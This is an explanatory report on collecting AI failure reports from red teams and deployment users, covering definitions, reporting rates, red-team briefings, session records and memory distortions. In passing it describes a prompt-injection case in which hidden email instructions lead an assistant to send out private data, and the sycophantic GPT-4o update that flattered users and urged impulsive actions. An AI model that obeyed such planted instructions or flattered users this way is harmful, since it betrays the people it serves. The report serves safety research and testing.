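# Eliciting failure reports from AI red teams and deployment users

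## What a failure report is and why failures go unreported

A failure report is a person's account of an AI system behaving wrongly or harmfully. Some reports include evidence such as a screenshot or a copied conversation, while others contain only a description. Companies that build AI systems depend on these reports because they cannot foresee everything people will do with a product after its release. The reports come from testers whom the company has asked to look for failures and from ordinary users who encounter them.

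Aviation, medicine and software security had reporting schemes long before chatbots, and most proposals for AI borrow from them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) draws lessons from nine safety-critical industries in the United States, including nuclear power, rail and pesticides. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, calls for a version of the adverse-event systems through which manufacturers, frontline workers and the public tell regulators about harmful products. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws, come from software security.

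### The basic terms

Suppose a customer tells a supermarket's AI recipe assistant that one of her dinner guests is allergic to peanuts, and several messages later it suggests a sauce with peanut butter in it. The assistant's tendency to lose track of an allergy is a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines flaws as conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

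If the guest eats the sauce and falls ill, that is an incident, a real event in which the system's behaviour led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. If the customer spots the peanut butter in the list of ingredients and throws the recipe away, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. In either case, the customer's message to the supermarket, with the conversation pasted in, is a failure report. She is a deployment user, someone who uses a released AI system for their own purposes, at home or at work.

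If the supermarket had asked six people to spend an afternoon before launch trying to get dangerous recipes out of the assistant, those six would have been a red team. A red team's task is to make an AI system fail so that its developer can study and fix the failures. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy.

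Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and their working definition includes near misses. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* uses "incident" only for actual harm and calls potentially harmful events "hazards". Longpre and colleagues use "hazard" for a set of conditions rather than an event. The case of the customer who threw the recipe away is therefore an incident under Wei and Heim's definition but a hazard under the OECD's. Anyone comparing totals from two databases has to check which events each one includes.

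### From failure to repair

Before a developer can repair a failure, the failure has to occur, and someone has to notice it, remember it and report it. The developer then has to understand the report, reproduce the failure and fix the system. Any of these steps can go wrong, including the first. Many failures never occur in front of a tester because, as Gailmard and colleagues point out, they depend on circumstances that arise only in real use.

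Many failures seem to go unreported because users don't notice them, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model marked 62,557 of them as containing a failure. In 79% of those, the failure was "invisible", meaning the user gave no overt sign of trouble. In 12% the user did give a sign, and the other 9% were mixed. Some users who gave no sign may still have noticed the failure. In the most common pattern, the "walkaway", the conversation just stops, and the user may have left knowing the answer was useless. Also, 63% of all the conversations had only one user message, so the user had no later message in which to complain. In longer conversations, the invisible share of failures fell to 50%. Potts and Sudhof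 also gave 2,000 of the old prompts to four newer models and found far fewer failures, most of them still invisible. These were all single-message exchanges, so the rerun adds little evidence about whether users notice failures.

People miss some failures because wrong output often looks right. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a small study at one institution, describes how plausible wording and the effort of checking let errors through. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 Americans, many of whom said they do check, though these are self-reports. Checking is harder with agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) includes, as one type of failure, users being unable to tell what an agent is doing, has done or will do next. The paper's examples include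 a Deloitte report, priced at A$440,000, whose fabricated research and quotations were discovered only after publication.

A person who notices a failure must then remember it until she writes it down. A customer who complains two days later may recall that the assistant ignored her allergy but forget how she had worded it or how many messages earlier she had mentioned it. The developer may need those details to reproduce the failure.

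Users report only a small share of the failures they notice. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, followed 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. Every answer had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which are the least demanding way to report. The developers pressed one or the other on 0.6% of turns, while an automatic classifier labelled the wording of about 7% of turns as negative. Nam and colleagues attribute the gap to people's unwillingness to interrupt their work. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, found a wider gap in the logs of a large Chinese assistant, where 40,000 sessions contained 65 presses of the dislike button and 10,337 repeated questions. People also repeat questions for reasons other than a bad answer, but those reasons would have to explain nearly all of the repeats to close the gap.

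Reporting rates can be high. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator. These collisions are easy to recognise, and aviation workers know where to report them. AI users often do not know where to report failures, and Longpre and colleagues found that even many AI researchers were unaware of the channels that OpenAI and Anthropic offer. People who know where to report may still not do so. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects public posts about AI systems that appear to deceive or work against their users, suggests that confidentiality keeps professional developers from sharing transcripts, and that public posts tend towards the dramatic. A bad response also discourages reporting. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a few users of AI companion apps describe reporting harm and meeting deflection,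 blame or silence. A moderator suggested to one of them that they had probably been trying to get round the app's safety rules.

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to make sense of a report they need to know the model, its version, the product through which the person reached it and the person's location, yet most reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Even a complete report seldom identifies the cause of the behaviour it describes. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) attributes this to how little anyone can infer about an AI system's workings from outside. The behaviour can also be hard to reproduce, because the same prompt can produce different answers and the developer may have changed the system since the report.

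The last step can fail even when people have spoken up in time. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made its answers markedly sycophantic. They flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The automated tests looked good, users in a small trial had liked the model, and no pre-launch test measured sycophancy, so OpenAI went ahead. A description as vague as "slightly off" is weak evidence against good test scores. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

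OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals it trained the model on. It believes that this feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, probably made the sycophancy worse. A rating records only whether someone was pleased or displeased, while a failure report also has to describe what went wrong.

### An invented example

Suppose, as an invented example, that a system fails 10,000 times in a month. Users notice 4,000 of the failures (40%) and report 200 of those (5%). Half of the reports contain enough for the developer to act on, which leaves 100 usable reports. Doubling any one of these three shares would double the number of usable reports to 200.

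| Change | Failures noticed | Reports to read | Usable reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Noticing rises from 40% to 80% | 8,000 | 400 | 200 |
| Reporting rises from 5% to 10% | 4,000 | 400 | 200 |
| Usable share rises from 50% to 100% | 4,000 | 200 | 200 |

Because the shares multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the number of usable reports, but some are harder to double than others. To double the usable share, the developer must eliminate every defective report, and that share can then rise no further. To double the reporting share, it needs reports from 200 of the 3,800 people who noticed a failure and kept quiet. One more percentage point of noticing adds 2.5 usable reports, a point of usability adds 2, and a point of reporting adds 20. In this example, the developer should spend its money on reporting unless a point there costs more than eight times as much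 as a point of noticing.

The answer changes with other starting values. A paid red team might write up 90% of what it notices. Perfect reporting would then add only a ninth to the total, and better evidence in each report could easily add more. The shares also affect each other. If a more prominent button doubles reporting to 10%, but the new reports contain so little evidence that the usable share falls to 25%, the developer still has 100 usable reports and has to read twice as many reports to find them.

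The 5% is probably too high for an ordinary chat product. If every repeated question, rephrased question, complaint and dismissal in Hong and colleagues' data counts as a failure that someone noticed, which is surely an overcount, the dislike button recorded about one in 240 of these failures. At that rate, the example would yield 8 usable reports.

### What people know and what logs hold

A developer that stores every conversation still needs reports, because a log doesn't show what happened after the conversation ended. Logs do preserve the exact wording, which people misremember, and they include the conversations that nobody complained about. But the supermarket's log ends with a recipe, and only the people at the table know whether the guest ate the sauce and what happened then.

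Logs often omit the user's purpose as well. Potts and Sudhof describe a common pattern, the "silent mismatch", in which the answer serves a different goal from the user's but is plausible enough that nobody remarks on it. A stranger reading the log may see a competent reply. Automated tests cover only what their authors had in mind. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that users can find failures nobody had thought to look for, because they know the setting they work in and the culture they live in.

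AI models can read far more logs than people can, which recovers some unreported failures but still misses many. Hong and colleagues asked 26 models to judge whether real users had been satisfied with an answer. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 61.5% of the answers that had left users dissatisfied, while DeepSeek V3 recognised 11.6%. All 26 were biased towards judging that users were satisfied. A model that Hong and colleagues trained on user feedback recognised 72.4%, so training can correct part of this weakness.

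People can misjudge answers too. Nam and colleagues note that a user may be annoyed by a correct answer she does not understand, or content with one that is subtly false. In *AI Incident Collection*, Frase and Dixon judge that reports from the public are likely to catch unexpected harms but unlikely to explain their mechanism. A report is therefore most useful with the conversation attached, because the person can say what mattered and the developer can check what the system produced.

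### Why testers and users need different methods

Red teamers search for failures under instructions, while users come across them when doing something else. A red teamer is therefore far more likely to notice the kind of failure she is looking for, but she may miss one that her instructions leave out. OpenAI's hands-on testing of the April update did not explicitly include sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

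Red teamers' findings and users' reports support different conclusions. If a red teamer gets a dangerous recipe after forty attempts, the developer learns that the assistant can produce one, but learns little about how often customers will receive it. A customer's report shows that the failure happens in ordinary use, but not how many other customers got the same recipe and didn't report it. Dai and colleagues observe that red teaming often takes place before release and draws on groups chosen in advance, whereas anyone affected by a released system could in principle send a report.

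An organiser has a red team's attention for hours. She can brief the testers, record everything they do, interview them afterwards and pay them. Her main worries are what the briefing omits and how well the testers describe what they found. A deployment user may give her only a few seconds, and is someone she has never met and cannot instruct. Reporting therefore has to be quick, the product has to attach the conversation and the version automatically, and longer questions have to wait for the few users who agree to a follow-up.

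Some people belong to both groups. Dai and colleagues note that during the sycophancy episode, users posted alarming answers they had deliberately provoked alongside others they had received without trying to. Developers need to know which answers were provoked, because those are evidence of what the model can do, while the unprovoked ones are evidence of what it does to customers.

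## Briefing a red team and recording its sessions

The organiser of a red team determines much of the result before testing begins by choosing which dangers to test for, which version of the system to test, whom to invite and how much to leave to the testers' imagination. She also has to make sure each session is recorded clearly enough for a developer who was not there to follow.

### The threat model

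A threat model describes the system, the ways it might fail and the circumstances in which it would fail, including who is using it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gives two examples from real exercises. In one, a company's AI assistant can send email and read private data, and an attacker hides instructions in a message so that the assistant sends the data out. In the other, a chatbot gives false legal advice to someone with no legal training, who acts on it and may be fined. Testing the email assistant requires people to play an attacker, while testing the chatbot requires people to ask honest questions and someone who knows the law to read the answers.

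*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) frames the matter as a question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For the supermarket's recipe assistant, one answer is a prankster who coaxes a poisonous recipe out of it and posts it online. Another is the customer with the allergic guest, who isn't trying to trick the assistant. If the supermarket tells its six testers only about the prankster, they will spend the afternoon on tricks and probably never hold the long, friendly conversation in which the assistant loses track of the allergy.

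Testers also need a rule for what counts as a failure. At a 2024 contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference, the organisers counted only behaviour that significantly violated the model card, the developer's published description of the model. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, contestants also had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce the bad output. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compares six earlier exercises and lists questions for organisers, including how much of a given risk is acceptable, which is easier to answer honestly before the results are in.

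### The version, the interface and the testers

A developer can give testers an early model without safeguards, a nearly finished one or the released product. Ahmad and colleagues explain the trade-off. Testing an early model gives the developer time to act, but safeguards added later will make some findings obsolete. The released product has every safeguard, including any monitoring of users, but customers are already using it. A supermarket that buys its model from another company gains little from testing a version without safeguards. It should test the app that customers will get, while it can still delay the launch.

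The interface also affects what testers can find. A programming interface lets them send prompts in bulk, while the consumer product shows them what customers will see. OpenAI has also used special platforms that display several answers to one prompt side by side. Some failures occur only through one interface. Red teamers working on GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model would sometimes imitate the user's own voice, which no text-only test could have revealed. CSET (2025), reporting on an AI testing workshop, notes that most exercises examine a model in isolation, although many feared harms depend on the larger system around it. If the supermarket's assistant looks up refund rules on the shop's website, testing the model alone will miss any errors in the lookup.

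CSET also warns that testers' expertise may not fit the aim of the exercise. For the supermarket, a dietitian and someone from the refund desk might be more useful than two more people who are good at tricking chatbots.

### Open exploration and assigned scenarios

The best-documented early exercise with open instructions took place before the release of ChatGPT, on models far weaker than today's. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 American crowdworkers for the AI developer Anthropic and collected 38,961 attacks. They asked them to "make the AI behave badly", offered a few sample topics and otherwise relied on the workers' creativity.

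Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective. Three reviewers per conversation later judged whether 1,000 of the attacks had succeeded. Their agreement was low, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

The open instructions produced attacks that a list of scenarios could easily have left out. Ganguli and colleagues were surprised by one small group of attacks about animal abuse and another that sought misinformation in subtle ways. Reviewers choosing from twenty topic labels often had to pick "Other".

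Google DeepMind tried the opposite approach. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, had software write each tester's instructions by filling in up to five blanks:

- the rule that the model should break
- how hard the tester should push
- the kind of use to imitate
- a topic, which the tester chose before starting
- for hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target

A supermarket version might read, "Get the assistant to suggest an unsafe meal without using tricks. Act as a parent planning a birthday party. Choose a dish before you begin, and mention a guest with a nut allergy." In January 2024, 225 testers produced 8,360 conversations following instructions of this kind.

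Because the software filled the blanks at random, Weidinger and colleagues could compare the results. Neither race nor gender alone significantly affected how often the model produced hate speech or stereotypes, but some combinations did. The model was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Open exploration would seldom yield enough comparable attempts to show this. Random assignment also let them test whether people attack more successfully when the target is their own demographic group. They found no significant difference.

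Testers can keep only so many of an assigned scenario's conditions in mind, and Weidinger and colleagues suggest that these constraints may make it harder for experts to use their knowledge. They recommend that experts treat the scenario as a starting point.

Weidinger and colleagues also compared STAR with two exercises that gave more open instructions, Anthropic's and a public event at DEF CON, and with conversations in which real users had flagged an answer as bad. They sorted a sample from each source into twenty topics. The table gives the number of conversations on five of those topics.

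| Topic | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 954 | 20 | 16 | 52 |
| Image analysis and software | 426 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Gender and race bias, women | 65 | 140 | 45 | 1,013 |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 13 | 797 | 35 | 39 |
| Account passwords and security | 83 | 9 | 476 | 10 |
| All twenty topics | 3,165 | 3,767 | 3,883 | 3,976 |

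Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open instructions do not give broader coverage than structured ones, because coverage in the open exercises was also concentrated, but in different areas. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of openness, because the exercises also differed in their testers and aims.

The column of users' flags is more troubling, because advice and software made up 44% of what users flagged but less than 1% of what the three red teams produced. Some of that gap is deliberate, since the red teams were looking for serious harm rather than poor advice or broken code. STAR's testers also could not upload documents. Still, a supermarket whose customers mostly want advice would learn little about their complaints by copying any of these briefings.

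Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of instructions in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. They then rewrote five real briefings so that each version named one of three kinds of harm at one of three levels of detail, and gave the 45 versions to an AI attacker, which made 22,500 attempts on five models.

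On average, the broadest wording succeeded in 18.3% of attempts, the middle level in 16.1% and the most specific in 17.3%. But for physical harm and loss of autonomy, success fell as the wording became more specific, while for psychological harm the most specific wording succeeded most often. On one well-guarded model, naming a particular physical harm cut the success rate from 13.9% to 5.3%, apparently because the explicit wording triggered refusals.

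Briefings with worked examples had a higher attack success rate than those without (21.7% against 14.4%), while briefings that defined the harm had a lower rate than those that didn't (15.1% against 18.7%). The second result is not a good reason to drop definitions, because there were only five original briefings, they differed in other ways too, and the attackers were AI models. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a definition may trigger a refusal. That is much less of a concern with human testers, who also need the definition to know what to write down. A high success rate also doesn't imply wide coverage, since an attacker can succeed many times with one trick.

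Ganguli and colleagues thought a mixture of open and assigned testing might be worthwhile. A sensible order is to start with open testing, because testers who have just read a list of scenarios will probably keep thinking of similar ones. After the open round, the organiser can also see which areas nobody tested and assign those.

### What builders of test datasets overlook

Many developers also test with datasets of adversarial prompts, and whoever builds one faces the same choices as someone briefing a team. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who create or reuse these datasets. It found that the builders often overlooked the context of use, the form of the interaction and the particular user.

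Nineteen of the 22 interviewees worked with single messages. A dataset of single messages can't include the supermarket's allergy failure, which takes several messages to develop. Many interviewees chose prompts because they were numerous, easy to get or accepted by other researchers, with little regard to where people would use the system. But the setting can determine whether an answer is harmful. One interviewee could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. Similarly, a peanut sauce is a good answer unless the user has mentioned the guest with the allergy.

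The builders also tended to test with a generic user in mind and seldom considered whether the user might be a child or an older adult. None of them had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science, although one said that judging instructions for making poison gas requires a professional.

These findings describe academic work better than company practice, because fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students and only three came from industry. Some of the interviews may also be a few years old, since one interviewee said the field was about a year and a half old, counting from ChatGPT's launch at the end of 2022.

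### What to record

For each session, the organiser should keep:

- the full transcript, including attempts that failed
- the version of the model and of the product around it, with any standing instructions the developer has given the model
- the settings, such as language, location, whether memory is on, and the temperature, which controls how much the answers vary
- the tool calls, meaning the requests that the assistant sends to other software, and what came back
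- the tester's intention, in a sentence she writes before each attempt
- a short note, with the time, whenever something surprises her

Software can log the transcript, version, settings and tool calls, but only the tester can say what she intended and what surprised her. Ganguli and colleagues had their crowdworkers describe each planned attack before starting it. Such a description shows a later reader whether the tester provoked the failure or stumbled on it. A note about what surprised her records what she had expected, which the transcript does not contain and an interviewer can ask about after the session.

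The record should include failed attempts because without them nobody can tell a safe area from an untested one. Feffer and colleagues point out in their work on framing that how few harms a red team finds in an area depends on its instructions as well as on the model. They recommend publishing the instructions with the results, or at least describing them if the exact text would be dangerous to publish.

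Ready-made testing software may not cover all this. CSET reviewed 23 red-teaming tools and related resources and found that over half of the evaluation tools used AI models to score answers, while none explicitly provided for human scoring. Many tools also report a single success rate, which is useful for comparing two versions of a system but doesn't show what went wrong in either. A long, complete log can overwhelm the reader, who can use the tester's notes to find where to start.

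OpenAI usually asks its red teamers to write up findings in a set format, which commonly includes the conversation, the category of the finding, a risk level and the reasoning behind that level. Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed 17 practitioners for *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, which they presented at DEF CON 34 in 2026. The practitioners agreed that every report should contain the threat model, details of the method, the harms that testers elicited, and actionable information for mitigating them. This last item is probably the hardest to supply because outside testers cannot see how the system works, but they can describe the conditions under which a failure appears and disappears.

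Here is an invented record of a harmless failure at the supermarket, in which the assistant made up a refund policy.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Session | Tester 3, 12 May, 14:10 to 14:40 |
| System | Recipe and shopping assistant, test build 2.3, in the phone app; model version and standing instructions in the attached log |
| Settings | English, UK store, memory off, temperature 0.7 |
| Threat model | An honest customer relies on the assistant for the shop's rules and loses money |
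| Instructions | Ask ordinary questions about orders and returns; use no tricks |
| Intention (14:12) | See whether it makes up a rule when I ask about an unusual case |
| What happened | I asked whether I could return an opened jar of saffron. It told me the shop refunds opened spices within 45 days. Full transcript attached |
| Tool calls | None, although the assistant can search the shop's policy pages |
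| Note (14:16) | Very exact number and no link. I expected "please ask in store" |
| Correct answer | No refunds on opened food; copy of the policy page attached |
| Repeats | Five new conversations with the same question: three invented policies, two correct answers |
| Harm | None in the test. A customer could lose the price of a jar and a trip to the shop. Low |
| For whoever fixes it | The assistant searched the policy pages in both correct runs and in none of the wrong ones |

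A screenshot would have shown the developer only that the assistant invented a policy. The tool calls suggest that it answers incorrectly when it skips the search. Five repeats cannot prove this, because even if searching made no difference, the two searches would coincide with the two correct answers one time in ten. But the repeats took the tester only a few minutes and gave the developer a good first guess.

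### How a poor briefing appears in the results

Red teams can produce many duplicate findings, which are easy to spot. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers reused a template that asked for an insulting term for a group beginning with a certain letter, varying the group and the letter. Anthropic paid per set of conversations, which rewarded speed. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues also blame time limits for testers returning to whichever risk area gave quick results. Stored datasets can contain duplicates too. Someone interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that a widely used collection of more than 100 harmful actions consisted mostly of rewordings. A briefing can reduce duplication by explaining when two findings count as one and telling testers to move on after a few examples of the same failure.

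Uneven coverage is hard to spot from the findings alone, because they don't show which attacks nobody tried. Ganguli and colleagues tested models trained on computer code as well as prose, but saw no attacks that asked for harmful code. They had considered suggesting such attacks in the instructions, but decided not to because they didn't want to limit the testers' creativity. About 50 of the testers also produced about 80% of the attacks, so the dataset largely reflects what those people thought of. An organiser can catch uneven coverage during the exercise by counting attempts, including failed ones, by topic and by tester.

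Some findings are useless because the briefing left out something the developer needed. The tests may have covered a version the developer has since replaced, or the testers may have lacked the knowledge to judge what they found. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers asked the model for bomb-building instructions, and Ganguli and colleagues were not sure those workers could tell working instructions from nonsense.

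Vague impressions are hard to act on, as OpenAI found when its testers thought the April 2025 update felt slightly off. A briefing can ask any tester with such an impression to attach three answers that prompted it and to write beside each one what they expected instead. This request also covers problems that nobody has foreseen, which a briefing cannot tell testers to look for.

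## How memory changes accounts of AI failures

A red teamer who has recorded her session can check what the assistant told her, but a customer who complains to the supermarket may have only her memory. Testers also rely on memory for anything they didn't write down. Memory loses details over time and can pick up new ones from other people, later reading and knowing how things turned out.

Most experiments on these effects used nonsense syllables, crime videos or accounts of old wars, so applying their results to AI failures is an inference. One recent experiment, however, tested what people remember of working with a chatbot.

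### A complaint written a week later

Suppose a customer tells the supermarket's assistant about some cooked rice that stood on the counter overnight. The conversation ends with a recipe for rice salad, and the salad makes her ill. A week later she writes to complain.

Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, repeated an experiment on forgetting that the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus carried out on himself in 1880. Dros, the only subject, learned rows of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite them, then relearned them after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days. They measured "savings", the share of the original effort that he no longer needed. A row took him about 31 repetitions to learn and 16 to relearn after 20 minutes, a saving of 47%. The saving fell to 28% after nine hours, 17% after six days and 4% after 31 days. Ebbinghaus still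 saved 21% after 31 days, but both men lost within hours most of what they had learned.

The customer will remember more than these figures suggest, because her conversation meant something to her, unlike the syllables Dros learned. But if her forgetting follows a curve of the same shape, she will lose more detail in the first few hours than in the rest of the week.

She may also misremember who suggested what. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans and write a sentence about each one. They did each step sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. About a week later, the researchers showed them the sentences and asked where the ideas and the wording had come from.

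People who had thought of the idea and written the sentence without the chatbot correctly identified the idea's source about 92% of the time. Accuracy fell to 64% when the idea was their own but they had used the chatbot to write the sentence, and to 38%, worse than guessing, when the idea was the chatbot's and they had written the sentence themselves. Participants also claimed to remember working on 39% of the sentences that the researchers had slipped in on familiar problems, and on average they overestimated their own accuracy.

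So the customer may write that the assistant told her to make a salad, when she had proposed it and the assistant had agreed and supplied a recipe. Both are failures, but volunteering dangerous advice needs a different fix from going along with a dangerous plan. Illness is more memorable than a brainstorming exercise, so she may remember who proposed the idea better than the people in the experiment did, but the supermarket should still check the log before it decides which failure to fix.

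### Details that arrive afterwards

The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues showed that the wording of a question can change what a witness reports. In one study, people who had watched a video of a car accident gave different estimates of the cars' speed depending on whether the question said the cars "hit" or "contacted" each other.

Loftus also worked on a recent experiment with AI interviewers. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery at a shop. Three of the four groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One was about a security camera where the robbers had supposedly left their car, although they had arrived on foot. One group used an online form, another used a chatbot with a fixed script, and the third used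 a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to agree with people's answers and elaborate on them. Everyone took a memory test straight afterwards and again a week later. The table gives the average share of the five points on which people had false memories.

| Interview before the test | Straight afterwards | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
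| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The agreeable chatbot produced significantly more false memories than either the scripted chatbot or the form. The scripted chatbot did not produce significantly more than the form, so the agreement seems to matter more than the chat format. People who were not interviewed also made more errors after a week, although the first memory test may have contributed to that.

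This result is a concern for a supermarket that takes complaints about an AI assistant through a chatbot. If the chatbot asks a customer when the assistant told her the rice was safe, then thanks her for confirming it, she may come to remember a statement the assistant never made. The same could happen if she asks the assistant itself what went wrong, because it may agree with whatever she suggests. Chan and colleagues tested memories of a video, so we can't tell from their figures how often this happens to users who complain.

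### Two testers who compare notes

In *Memory conformity* (2003), Gabbert, Memon and Allan showed each member of a pair a different video of the same crime. Each video contained details that the other lacked, but the researchers let the pair believe they had seen the same video. Some pairs discussed what they had seen before each person wrote down what they remembered, and others did not. Of the people who had talked, 71% reported at least one detail they could only have learned from the discussion. Adults aged 18 to 30 were as susceptible as those aged 60 to 80.

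Suppose that two of the supermarket's testers have coffee together before writing up their sessions. One describes how the assistant invented a 45-day refund period for opened spices. The other had also asked about returns but received a vague answer with no number. When she writes her report, she may remember being given a number. The supermarket then has two apparently independent reports of an invented policy, although only one tester saw it.

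Her transcript would reveal the borrowed number, but transcripts help much less with impressions. If six testers report that a new model feels cold, the developer cannot tell from the transcripts whether each noticed it independently or one mentioned it to the others.

Discussion can also correct errors, so keeping testers apart permanently would be a mistake. *Recounting a Common Experience* cites studies in which pairs of witnesses gave more accurate testimony when an interviewer questioned them together. The organiser can get both independent accounts and corrections if the two testers each write their own account before comparing them, and the original versions are kept. This order is an inference from research on witnesses.

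### A tester who has read the explanation

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was. Fischhoff demonstrated this in a classic study, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). He gave students a short description of a historical event or a therapy case and four possible outcomes. One description covered a war in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkas of Nepal. Some students judged the likelihood of each outcome from the description alone. Others first read that one of the four had happened, and Fischhoff varied which one.

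Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave that outcome a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those who did not know the outcome. Across all the passages, reporting an outcome raised its judged likelihood by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Fischhoff then asked a new group to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the effect was still 9.2 points.

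Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after some defeats.

Fischhoff describes another study that comes closer to a tester's position. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of events such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to remember their estimates. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had.

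Later evidence is mixed. The entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists two failed replications and one successful one, which had 890 participants and repeated the experiment in which people try to set the outcome aside. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (2022), people who had first judged with hindsight lowered their estimates from 59% to 49% when they were then asked to judge with foresight, so hindsight bias may depend partly on how people understand the question.

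*Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (2021) separates two parts of hindsight bias. After learning the outcome, people rated it as less foreseeable than before, the reverse of the usual result. Yet their memory of what they had expected still shifted towards the outcome, and this shift matters most for a tester's account.

Before OpenAI publicly described its April 2025 update as sycophantic, some testers said it felt slightly off. If interviewed today, some of them might sincerely remember noticing the flattery, and might describe an exchange as decisive when they had barely noticed it at the time. OpenAI would then conclude that it had failed to listen to testers who had identified the problem, although their original remark was too vague to show that. A developer should therefore collect testers' written accounts before sending them its own explanation.

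### Comparing accounts with logs

The largest body of evidence on how self-reports compare with logs concerns phone and social media use. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, combined 66 comparisons from 44 studies. The correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38, so the reports accounted for only about 14% of the variation in logged use. In a smaller set of 49 comparisons, three reported averages came within 5% of the logged average, 23 were too high, and 23 were too low.

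A developer can't correct for these errors by scaling every report up or down, because some reports are too high and others too low. In *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* (2022), for example, 319 students reported an average of 146 minutes of social media a day, but their logged use averaged 102.

These studies asked about amounts of routine behaviour. Someone who becomes ill because of a bad answer will probably remember that it happened, because it is a single, unusual event. The media research is a better guide to the vaguer claims in a complaint, such as "it does this all the time" or "I use it for an hour a day". A developer that has logs should measure these amounts from the logs instead of relying on the user's estimate.

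Researchers do not yet know how closely users' accounts of harm from chatbots match what happened. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 accounts that a support group had collected, 95 from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners and others close to someone affected. They had no chat logs. Only 86 of the accounts gave a date for the start of the harm, so the others are hard to connect with a particular version of a chatbot. Pairs of clinicians who read the accounts agreed only moderately about whether the person had been deluded. Morrin and colleagues suggest that short accounts written afterwards may contain too little information to judge this.

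The two groups of accounts also differed in how often they mentioned isolation (by 54 percentage points) and loss of insight (by 38 points), with loss of insight more common in the accounts by other people. A relative may recognise a delusion when the person experiencing it doesn't. But these gaps don't measure errors of memory, because the two groups mostly described different people and relatives may write in about the more severe cases.

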